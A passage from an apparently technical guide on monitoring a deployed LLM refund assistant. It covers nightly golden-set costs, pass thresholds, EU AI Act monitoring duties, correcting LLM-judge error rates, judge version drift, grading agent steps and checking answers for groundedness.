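The cost of a run, before grading, is:

items × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose each request contains 3,000 tokens of instructions, policy passages and conversation, and each answer has 300. At $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the prices Chauvin and colleagues use, one answer costs $0.009 + $0.0036 = $0.0126. All 400 answers cost $5.04 a night, or about $1,840 a year, and asking each question three times would triple that. An LLM judge adds the cost of at least one more call per answer.

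The bill can also rise without any change to the test. If a new default makes the model reason at length and produce 1,500 tokens per answer instead of 300, the nightly cost rises from $5.04 to $10.80. The increase in tokens would appear in the stored counts even if the score hadn't changed.

DailyBench, a project by Jacob Phillips, ran a version of the HELM Lite benchmark on five models four times a day, for five dollars a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because of the cost. By then it would have spent about $200 on 800 tests. An online shop can justify that sum more easily than a public project can. However, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, keep a daily public benchmark going at just under $50 for a complete run. They also note that running the Holistic Agentic Leaderboard once, with nine models and nine benchmarks,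 cost $40,000.

The shop can afford to spend $5 a night running the full set. If the assistant became an agent that takes many steps to settle a claim, and each answer cost ten times as much, the full set would cost $50.40 a night, or $352.80 a week for 2,800 answers. The shop could instead ask 100 items on each of six nights and all 400 items twice on Sunday. That makes 600 + 800 = 1,400 answers a week and costs $176.40, half as much.

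The 100 daily items should come from every slice and stay the same each night. Sunday's answers to those 100 continue the daily series. However, a regression confined to the other 300 items could start on Monday and go undetected until Sunday.

### Setting pass marks

A release test needs a rule for when to block a change. Chishti and colleagues give an example for a coding assistant, with a separate threshold for each kind of risk. They concede that they chose the thresholds by intuition. More than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, some of which are mandatory. All structured output must have the right format, and the security tests must find no violations. An update that misses any threshold must be reviewed before the team adopts it. The separate thresholds serve the same purpose as slices.

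Maiorano compares each candidate with the latest baseline. Policy compliance is a hard gate, so a run that breaks the policy, for example by asking a customer for a password, can't pass however good its other scores. Maiorano tested the gates by damaging a prompt in two ways and running each version on 60 tickets from each of two collections. Removing the safety rules cut policy compliance from 97% to zero in one collection and from 93% to zero in the other. Biasing how the model sorted tickets raised sorting accuracy by 7 percentage points in the customer-support collection but cut policy compliance by 8. The gates rejected all four runs.

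The missing safety rules were easy to catch. The other rejections are weaker evidence, because the undamaged prompt also broke the policy on two tickets in one collection and four in the other. It would have failed a strict no-violations rule. Maiorano didn't report running an unchanged prompt through the gates a second time, so the results don't show how often the gates would reject a harmless update.

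One of the rejected runs also seems to be missing a ticket. In the IT collection, the biased prompt's reported policy compliance fell by only 1.8 points, to 91.5%. The run supposedly covered 60 tickets, but no whole number out of 60 gives 91.5%, while 54 out of 59 does. Its other two success rates also fit 59. If the missing ticket had counted as a failure, compliance would have been 90%, a drop of 3.3 points.

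For the shop, a zero-failure rule makes sense only for things the assistant normally never does, such as asking for a full card number. The rule would raise an alarm every night if applied to the 40 high-stakes items, where the baseline score is 82.5%. A pass mark of exactly 90% for the whole set wouldn't work either, because a healthy assistant with a true accuracy of 90% would fall below it on nearly half of nights.

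A shop can hold back its own update after a failed release test. It can't block a change the provider has already made when a nightly run fails, so it has to decide in advance how to respond. The options Chishti and colleagues list include adapting the prompt and switching to a fallback, followed by more testing.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask

*Article 72* of the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after deployment, but only for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The duty falls on the "provider", which here means the company that puts the system on the market, whether or not it trained the model. The provider must write a monitoring plan, systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article doesn't require a golden set or specify how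 often to test. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan, which *EU Digital Omnibus on AI (2026)*, a law firm's timeline, describes as voluntary.

The start date is less clear. *Digital Policy Alert's Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI covered by certain EU product laws. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. If the tracker is right, a company may already have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet bind it.

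The shop's refund assistant is unlikely to be affected. A system can count as high-risk by being a safety component of a product, but the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes systems that only assist users or make a service more efficient.

NIST's report, by Rao and colleagues, draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with more than 250 participants, and sets no requirements. Participants complained about the cost of monitoring and the lack of good reference datasets, and wanted thresholds for deciding when a change in performance calls for action. The report leaves open how often to monitor and whether events or the calendar should determine this. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

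## Grading the answers, and keeping the grader constant

The shop's nightly run saves 400 answers, which a grader then scores. The grader can misjudge individual answers. It can also start grading differently than before, which shifts the scores on the chart even when the quality of the assistant's answers hasn't changed.

### Graders, from most to least repeatable

An exact-match grader passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference. It always gives the same answer the same grade. It suits items with one short correct output, such as a decision code like `STORE_CREDIT` that the assistant sends to the shop's software. It doesn't work for customer replies, because it rejects any wording that differs from the reference.

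A programmatic check is a small program that inspects the assistant's answer or actions and returns a pass or a fail. After the headphones conversation, the program can confirm from the dummy account that the assistant issued the right amount of store credit and no refund. Anthropic ranks code-based grading as the fastest and most reliable kind. But a program tests only what its author thought of, so an assistant that issued the correct credit and then told the customer a refund was coming would pass this check.

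A text-similarity grader compares the wording of the answer with the wording of the reference. Microsoft's version for its Azure service returns a number between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the pass mark. But sentences with similar wording can have opposite meanings. "You can get store credit but not a refund" and "You can get a refund but not store credit" contain the same nine words, so if one is the reference and the other is the answer, a measure that counts shared words gives the answer full marks even though it is wrong.

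An LLM judge reads the question, the answer and usually a reference answer and rubric, then returns a verdict or score, often with an explanation. It can recognise a correct answer even when its wording is unfamiliar. One of the GRAFITE tests by Lee and colleagues asks for the area of a triangle, and the judge's guideline requires the correct formula and a result that exactly matches the reference.

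Vague instructions make a judge worse. A sample grader in OpenAI's documentation awards 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 otherwise, with a pass mark of 0.5. An answer telling the headphones customer that a full refund is available until day 60 is somewhat similar to the reference, so it could pass. A rubric such as "fail any answer that promises a refund" leaves less room for interpretation. Some judge models are designed specifically to compare an answer with its source documents.

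Lee and colleagues use a panel of three judges and pass an answer if its average score exceeds 0.5, which takes at least two votes. This reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also among the four models under test, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that judges can favour answers from models in their own family.

Human reviewers can read everything and notice faults that no rubric mentions, but they are the least repeatable graders because they are slow and don't always agree. In *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), nine experts rated the work of AI agents, and their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human verdicts still define the right grade, so the shop has to check its other graders against them.

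It makes sense to give each item the most repeatable grader that can decide it. GitHub grades simple true-or-false questions automatically and uses an LLM judge for complex answers. Its staff routinely audit the judge's verdicts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the shop uses an LLM judge for all 400 items.

### Measuring the judge's mistakes

The shop takes 200 answers from its stored runs, 100 that its staff labelled right and 100 that they labelled wrong, and gives them to the judge without the labels. The judge passes 95 of the right answers, a true-pass rate of 95%, and 20 of the wrong ones, a false-pass rate of 20%.

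The shop needs both rates because simple agreement is misleading when most answers are right. On the baseline run, with 360 right answers and 40 wrong ones, this judge would agree with the staff about 374 times out of 400, or 93.5%. A judge that passed everything would agree 360 times, or 90%, and would never detect a regression.

On that baseline run, the judge passes 342 of the 360 right answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. The chart therefore shows 350 passes, or 87.5%, for an assistant that is right 90% of the time. The shop can undo the distortion with a formula:

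true rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Here the formula gives (87.5 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 67.5 / 75 = 90%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that it follows because every pass is either a right answer the judge recognised or a wrong one it let through. If *t* is the true rate, the observed rate is 0.95*t* + 0.20(1 − *t*), and solving for *t* gives the formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the judge has to beat random guessing, meaning it must pass right answers more often than wrong ones.

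An imperfect judge also makes real changes look smaller. If the assistant gets 352 items right instead of 360, its true score drops two points, but the observed score drops only 1.5, from 87.5% to 86%. The observed change is the true change multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the judge passes correct and incorrect answers, which here is 0.75.

The formula can give impossible scores for small slices. If the judge passes 49 of 50 easy items, the corrected score is (98 − 20) / 75, or 104%. This might be luck, or the judge might make fewer mistakes on easy items than on the labelled set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. It set the corrected figure to zero whenever the observed rate was below the judge's false-pass rate of 3.2%, which would have made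 the figure negative. It measured the judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704. Some of those compared two human reviewers, a combination missing from the labelled set, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over "plausible but untested".

Asking staff to overrule the judge where it looks wrong doesn't replace the correction. GRAFITE's users rated this option highly, but staff are most likely to look at the failures. In the baseline run, they would change 18 of the 50 failed answers to passes because those answers were right, but leave the 8 wrong answers that had passed. The score would rise from 87.5% to 92%, making it too high instead of too low. Staff who audit a judge also need to read some of its passes.

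### How precise the corrected score is

The corrected 90% is uncertain, partly because the shop estimated the judge's error rates from only 200 answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for chance in which questions are in the test and which answers are in the labelled set. For the shop, this interval is about 84% to 98%. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes would be narrower, from 84% to 91%, but centred on the wrong number.

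The method was tested on simulated data with a judge that passed 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of mistake canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they would be of little help in spotting a two-point drop.

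The mix of right and wrong answers in the labelled set affects the width of the interval. When most of the assistant's answers are right, uncertainty about how often the judge rejects right answers widens the interval most. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two groups. For the shop, it gives roughly 157 right answers and 43 wrong ones, which would narrow the interval from 14.5 points to about 13. I'd still keep the even split here, because a nightly check needs enough wrong answers to detect when the judge starts accepting more or fewer of them.

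If the shop wanted to measure the assistant's accuracy only once, it would do better without the judge. Staff who graded 200 randomly chosen answers themselves would get an estimate with a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 7 for the corrected judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges gave a more precise estimate than human grading with the same number of labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human grading.

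The judge is useful because the team can reuse the labels every night. A mistake in the judge's estimated error rates pushes every night's score in the same direction, so most of it cancels out when the team compares two nights, as long as the judge's actual error rates stay the same.

The judge's error rates may change when the assistant's model changes, because some models' mistakes are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. So if the shop moves its assistant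 to a new model, it should label some of the new model's answers before trusting the old rates.

Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference. The basic method takes the human score on the labelled answers and adds the judge's pass rate on the nightly answers minus its pass rate on the labelled ones. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

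Lee, Zeng and colleagues object that such methods are biased if the labelled set has a different share of right answers from the test. The shop's set shows that this bias can be large. People passed 50% of the labelled answers and the judge passed 57.5%, so the basic method would subtract 7.5 points from the observed 87.5% and report 80%. The two papers are largely compatible because their methods have different requirements. The Rogan–Gladen correction works with a set that is half wrong answers but needs stable error rates. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled set that resembles the answers being scored, which the shop could get by labelling a random sample of the new model's answers.

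Whichever method a team uses, Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates with their confidence intervals, along with the size and source of the labelled set. If the rates are poor, the team should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a formula that makes the results look better.

### When the judge changes

Suppose the provider updates the judge and improves it, cutting its false-pass rate from 20% to 10%. On the same baseline answers, the judge now passes 342 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so the observed score falls from 87.5% to 86.5%. That drop is two-thirds as large as the one a real two-point regression would cause.

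Correcting the score with the old error rates gives (86.5 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 88.7%, which still looks like a regression. Using the new rates gives (86.5 − 10) / (95 − 10) = 90%, the same as before.

Updating a judge model does not always improve it. In October 2026, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models as judges. Each judge graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct if it matched the human grade exactly. The researchers kept two prompts fixed. UMBRELA asks for a grade directly, while EXAM has the judge work through a set of questions about each passage.

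According to the paper, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini under the UMBRELA prompt lost 28% of the judgments that the older model had got right. The real loss was probably greater, because overall accuracy fell from about 58% to 37%, more than a 28% loss of correct judgments could cause. The figures fit if the 28% is a share of all judgments, in which case the newer model got nearly half of the older model's correct judgments wrong. Under EXAM, the same upgrade lost 11.5%, and overall accuracy rose.

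An upgrade can thus help with one prompt and do serious harm with another. Even upgrades that raised accuracy overturned some correct judgments. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 under UMBRELA, but it got 5.7% wrong that the older version had got right. For the upgrade from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the figure was only 2.3%. Random variation doesn't explain the changes in accuracy, at least for the Gemini Flash models. Their accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points when Yu and colleagues repeated the test three times.

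The researchers also looked for the causes of the losses. In 18% of the losses under EXAM in the Gemini Flash family, the newer model reasoned soundly about the passage but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. This is worrying for anyone who audits a judge by reading its explanations. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the same family, classified the causes, and the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand. Losses are also more likely on a four-level scale than on a pass/fail scale, because a judge that gives a 1 instead of a 2 counts as wrong.

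A new version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the old one, though many people expect it to be stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same machine-learning research proposals to old and new versions of several models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so a person skimming the explanations might not have noticed that the scores had become useless. On code reviews, the same version could still tell good work from bad, so the shop has to test a new judge on refund answers rather than rely on its reputation on other tasks.

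Zhang and Yang recommend a test of about 200 calls on labelled examples before switching judges. They advise against using the new judge if it no longer distinguishes good work from bad. If it ranks the examples differently, they recommend regrading everything or keeping the old judge. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, they suggest adjusting the scores. They settled on the exact thresholds after seeing part of their data. One threshold rejects a judge that gives more than half of the examples the same score, which makes no sense for pass-or-fail grades because a good assistant should get mostly passes. The shop can instead check the gap between the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates.

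*PromptOps* (2026) describes how even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because the cases it grades have changed. A golden set limits this by keeping the questions the same, but the answers can still change. A new assistant might write longer and more confident replies than those in the labelled set, and the judge might miss more of its mistakes.

### Grading an agent's steps

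A single grade is less informative when the assistant is an agent that takes many steps. Suppose an agent handles a refund claim by planning the work, choosing the order-lookup tool, filling in the order number, running the lookup and writing a reply. If it fills in the wrong number, it will get another customer's delivery date, and the reply will be wrong even though the agent read the date correctly.

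AgentEval records which of an agent's steps feed into which others, and an LLM judge scores each step from 1 to 5 on a rubric for that type of step. The judge scores later steps on what the agent did with the information it had. When a step scores below a threshold, AgentEval checks whether any step that fed directly into it also failed. If so, it attributes the failure to the lowest-scoring of those steps. Otherwise, it marks the step itself as the root cause.

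Guo and colleagues tested this on agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. Human experts had found 195 failing steps among 987, and the researchers compared how many of them each method caught:

| Method | Failing steps found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge on the final output only | 41% | 8% |
| 47 hand-written rules | 58% | 5% |
| LLM judge on each step separately | 67% | 15% |
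| AgentEval | 89% | 7% |

The comparison with final-output grading is a little unfair, because a judge given only the last step can't find an earlier failure unless it spoils the result. The 41% therefore doesn't mean that such a judge misses 59% of bad answers. The last two rows are a more informative comparison. Both used the same judge and rubrics, so the improvement came from tracking how the steps depend on one another. The rules raised the fewest false alarms but missed 42% of the failures, as you'd expect from programmatic checks.

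To test whether AgentEval detects regressions, Guo and colleagues simulated six kinds of update on each of the three agents. They report that 88% of its alarms were correct and that it caught 94% of the regressions. It's unclear what they counted. If they counted the 18 combinations of update and agent, only 15 correct alarms, 2 false alarms and 1 missed regression would produce those percentages. That accounts for all 18, but AgentEval reportedly also let through a harmless rewording of a prompt, as it should have. They may have counted individual steps or repeated runs instead.

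The results in real use were more modest. Three engineering teams tried AgentEval for four months and received 23 pre-release alerts about possible regressions. They judged 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. One alert that looked genuine shows the value of checking slices separately. A change to the document agent improved its average performance by 2 points but made it 11 points worse on long documents.

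AgentEval's judge was a dated snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, but in the pilot, the system could fall back on GPT-4o-mini, and then on Llama 3 70B, if GPT-4o was unavailable. In the researchers' tests, those two judges found 83% and 80% of failing steps, compared with 89% for GPT-4o, and raised more false alarms. Fallbacks are useful while engineers are developing an agent. In a nightly evaluation, however, switching judges during an outage could change the score, so the team should wait and grade the saved answers later with the usual judge.

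### Keeping the grader constant

The first precaution is to pin the judge to a dated snapshot and store its name, prompt and settings with every score. Even a one-line change to the grading prompt counts as a new judge. The shop's assistant and judge also shouldn't share a floating alias, because if the alias switched to a new model, the answers and the grades would change on the same night.

Pinning the grader to a snapshot isn't enough because, as with the assistant, the provider can still change the software that serves the snapshot and will eventually retire it. Providers retire grading tools too. OpenAI is phasing out the graders built into its evaluation and fine-tuning services, so teams that depend on them will have to replace them. The shop can keep its rubrics and checks in its own code, and it could run an open-weight judge on its own machines if it needs the weights to stay fixed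 for years.

It should also keep the 200 labelled answers and have the judge grade them again every night. Changes to the assistant can't alter these stored answers or their labels, so if the judge passes 20 of the wrong answers on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, the change is in the judge. A few repeat runs at the start will show how much its grades normally vary.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this idea by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through a stream of answers. With 200 labelled examples and one regraded at every fifth position in the stream, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 examples and one regraded at every twentieth position, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each. The switch took a lot of regrading to detect because the new judge was more lenient by at most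 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li also made a judge harsher by telling it to choose the lower score when in doubt. On assistants' answers, the best setting correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly identified the product in the other 10. Running an ordinary significance test after every new grade raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

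Li gives a price of $0.00156 a call for a strong judge, so regrading 200 short answers costs about 31 cents a night. Regrading requires no new human labels, even when the team changes judges, because the new judge can grade the same set.

When the judge changes, the shop should have the new one regrade the stored answers, starting with the baseline. In the example, the new judge passes 346 of the baseline answers, so 86.5% becomes the figure to compare with later nights. Regrading a month of runs, or 12,000 answers, costs about $19 at the same price. The shop then has a chart on which one judge has graded every point. Regrading can also help find the cause of an unexplained drop. The shop should keep the old grades too, since they record what the staff saw when they decided whether to act.

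## Checking answers against the documents the model was given

An answer can match its reference and still contain something false. Suppose the assistant correctly offers the headphones customer store credit, then promises a free return label that the shop's documents don't mention. A grader that checks only for store credit and a closed refund window will pass this answer. A groundedness check can catch this promise because it compares every statement in the answer with the documents the model received. The check suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems like the refund assistant, which answer from fetched passages.

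### From an answer to a score

Suppose the assistant writes: "Your headphones arrived 35 days ago, so our 30-day refund window has closed. You can still get store credit until day 60, and we'll email you a free return label." The check splits this reply into claims, pairs each claim with the relevant sources, gives the claim a verdict and combines the verdicts into a score.

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
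|---|---|---|
| The headphones arrived 35 days ago | Order record | Supported |
| The 30-day refund window has closed | Order record and refund policy | Supported |
| The customer can get store credit until day 60 | Refund policy | Supported |
| The shop will email a free return label | None | Not found |

The documents support three of the answer's four claims, so it scores 75%. If the answer had offered store credit until day 90, that claim would be marked "contradicted". A stricter score counts only fully supported answers, so this answer would fail.

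The two scores can differ over a whole run. If the 400 answers contain 1,600 claims and 32 of those lack support, 98% of claims are supported. But if the 32 are in 32 different answers, 8% of customers get an answer with an unsupported claim. Padding also raises the share of supported claims. If the assistant had repeated four more details from the order record, the headphones answer would score seven out of eight, or 87.5%, despite the invented label. The strict score is the better headline figure for the shop. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark of 1,719 requests, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, that also fails a whole answer for a single unsupported claim.

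Splitting an answer more finely doesn't always help. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, found that breaking sentences into single facts raised GPT-4's accuracy as a checker by 0.3 points and lowered that of their own best model by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. Splitting a long answer into sentences looks more useful. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checker that their company sells. On news summaries of several sentences, it correctly judged 15 that one of its component models misjudged when reading the whole summary at once. Eight of those 15 depended on reading one sentence at a time. The shop should keep its chosen method fixed, since a new way of splitting changes the score.

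The pairing step can also go wrong. *Deepchecks* (2026) describes a commercial tool that retrieves the most relevant passages for each statement before scoring it. MiniCheck counts a claim as supported if any single document supports it. The second claim in the table would fail that test, because the delivery date is in the order record and the 30-day limit is in the policy. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that splitting documents into 500-token pieces made a checker more likely to reject claims whose wording came from different pieces. The shop's requests are short enough for the checker to read everything the model read, including the order record and the customer's earlier messages.

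The shop should record "contradicted" and "not found" as separate verdicts, though many checkers merge them. A contradicted claim suggests the model misread a passage. A claim that isn't found may be invented, or it may be true and come from a page the search component didn't fetch. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models added baseless information much more often than they contradicted their sources, especially when answering questions. Some of the additions may have been true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. The paper still counts these as hallucinations, but tags them so that other users can decide differently. The FACTS judges have a further label for sentences that need no support, such as greetings.

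### How accurate the checkers are

Entailment classifiers are small models that decide whether a passage supports a claim. To train MiniCheck, Tang, Laban and Durrett had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences combined. GPT-4 then wrote versions that left out one of the two sentences and so no longer supported the claim. MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4's accuracy on 13,000 test claims, and checking them cost $0.24 instead of $107.

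HHEM, made by the software company Vectara, gives a summary a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination and ranks models this way on a public leaderboard. According to Hobbs and Hinson, as of 22 October 2026 HHEM flagged between 6.5% and 19.2% of the summaries by the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. These rates include HHEM's own mistakes.

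The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that fine-tuned detectors perform poorly on a difficult set of human-labelled summaries. An LLM judge agreed with people much more often when it was given a few labelled summaries of the same source. This method suits a golden set, because the shop has old answers to every item and staff could label a few of them.

Span detectors mark the exact words that lack support, such as "a free return label". RAGTruth, a dataset for training them, contains nearly 18,000 answers from six models in which annotators marked the unsupported phrases. When Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on it, the model found 81% of the answers that contained a hallucination, and 77% of its flags were right. GPT-4 Turbo, used with a prompt instead of this training, found 98%, but only 47% of its flags were right. Both models did much worse at marking the exact words.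 *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) presents a newer detector that also covers code and the output of tools. A detector of this kind might suit an agent that looks up orders. The new detector had an F1 score of 0.689 for marking the right words, against 0.642 for an earlier detector, LettuceDetect. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

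LLM judges need no training, but they make many mistakes. The first version of FACTS Grounding used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even with the best of seven prompts for each, they passed between 32% and 56% of the answers that people had marked as ungrounded. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) replaced them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and tested the new judges on 320 labelled answers. Based on the published rates, 68 of these answers were ungrounded, and Gemini caught 33 of them while GPT-5 caught 46. GPT-5 also rejected 69 of the 252 grounded answers.

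*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a trained detector, a fine-tuned Mistral model, on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The judge caught 86% of the hallucinated answers, and 48% of its flags were correct. The Mistral model caught 70%, and 64% of its flags were correct. On the paper's own test, TRIVIA+, the judge did slightly better overall, but every method got worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. The Mistral model scored an F1 of 0.996 on hallucinations that a model had been told to write, compared with about 0.67 on natural ones. A team that tests its checker on made-up errors will therefore overestimate how well it works.

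LLM-AggreFact compares different kinds of checker on 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven collections, including RAGTruth. It scores them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The figures below come from *HalluGuard* (2025), *ThinknCheck* (2026) and Hobbs and Hinson.

| Checker | Average of the 11 collections | RAGTruth alone |
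|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 77.2% | not given |
| MiniCheck-7B, a larger MiniCheck | 77.4% | 84.0% |
| ThinknCheck-1B | 78.1% | not given |
| Clef | 79.0% | 87.3% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 87.8% |

Clef and nimble-v4-max are decision models, a type released in 2026 that answers a question with a probability instead of text. GauntletScore combines three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Its average has a margin of error of about one point, so the order of the top few places means little.

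Faulty labels may partly explain why scores have risen so little since MiniCheck-7B. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that at least 9.1% of the examples it collected from fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), re-annotating 408 RAGTruth examples raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865, so some of the "false alarms" in tests on RAGTruth were probably real errors that the original annotators missed.

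A checker with a good average score can still do poorly on a new subject. MiniCheck-7B scored 50%, no better than guessing, on a set of scientific claims called SciFact. *FISCAL* (2025) measured its accuracy at 59% to 72% on three sets of financial claims. Training it on synthetic financial examples raised its accuracy from 72% to 87% on FISCAL's own set, but only from 59% to 63% on one of the others. The shop needs to test any checker on labelled refund answers, as it would any other judge.

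Two checkers with similar scores can also make different mistakes. Godbole and Jia compared MiniCheck-7B with GPT-4 Turbo on 14 collections. On five of them, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either flagged. All five checkers they studied tended to miss small errors in copied text and to reject correct paraphrases. A checker could therefore easily miss a mistake that is expensive for the shop, such as a policy sentence copied word for word except for "60 days" changed to "90 days". If a new model paraphrases more than the old one, the flag rate may rise even if the new model invents no more than the old one did.

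GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers, a possible remedy for the first problem, caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

A newer approach uses a language model's internal activations instead of its written verdict. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) have an "observer" model read the documents, question and answer, then train a simple classifier on the activations from one of its middle layers. This works even when the assistant's own model is closed. The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher than that of asking the observer directly. AUROC is the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a random grounded one. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) notes that this kind of measure does not account for how rare hallucinations are.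 A team still has to choose a cut-off that suits the number of flags it can review.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 2% of the 1,600 claims lack support. The shop's checker catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. The middle column of the table shows the checker's results. The last column shows its results after the assistant has got worse, so that twice as many claims lack support.

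| | 2% unsupported | 4% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 32 | 64 |
| Correct flags (80% of those) | 26 | 51 |
| False flags (5% of the rest) | 78 | 77 |
| All flags | 104 | 128 |
| Flag rate | 6.5% | 8% |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 40% |

The true hallucination rate has doubled, but the flag rate has risen by only 1.5 percentage points. Nearly all claims are supported, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than the real hallucinations do. The change is much clearer when staff read the flagged claims, because they would confirm 26 hallucinations on the first night and 51 on the second.

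These error rates are realistic, perhaps a little optimistic. On RAGTruth, one of GauntletScore's component models caught 78.9% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 7.3% of supported ones. GauntletScore itself caught 90.8% and wrongly flagged 15.1%, which gives it the higher balanced accuracy. But if only 2% of claims lacked support, about 11% of GauntletScore's flags would be correct, compared with 18% of the component model's. The shop should therefore compare checkers at the rate of unsupported claims it expects, rather than by leaderboard rank.

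False alarms also add up within an answer. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 18.5% of fully supported answers with four claims. Godbole and Jia saw errors grow this way in practice. On one set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the rate of unsupported claims by up to 13 percentage points, and the rate of summaries containing at least one such claim by up to 30.

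The correction for a judge's known error rates works here in principle, but it needs enough unsupported claims to measure how often the checker catches them. A random sample of 200 of the shop's claims would contain about four unsupported ones. Godbole and Jia tested the correction on RAGTruth by measuring the checker's error rates on one model's answers and applying them to five other models. When they measured those rates on the model that made the fewest errors, the estimated hallucination rate for one set of news summaries was off by an average of 65.6 points, up from 4.5. The shop should add unsupported claims from past failures to its labelled set.

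Godbole and Jia had more success when they moved the cut-off until the number of flags matched the number of errors people had found. This reduced the average mistake on the same summaries to 2.3 points. A stricter cut-off can also make a change easier to see. If it lowered the share of errors caught to 60% and the false-flag rate to 0.8%, the shop's flag rate would be about 2% at baseline and 3.2% after the true rate doubled, but the checker would miss 40% of the invented claims.

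### Items that test reliance on the documents

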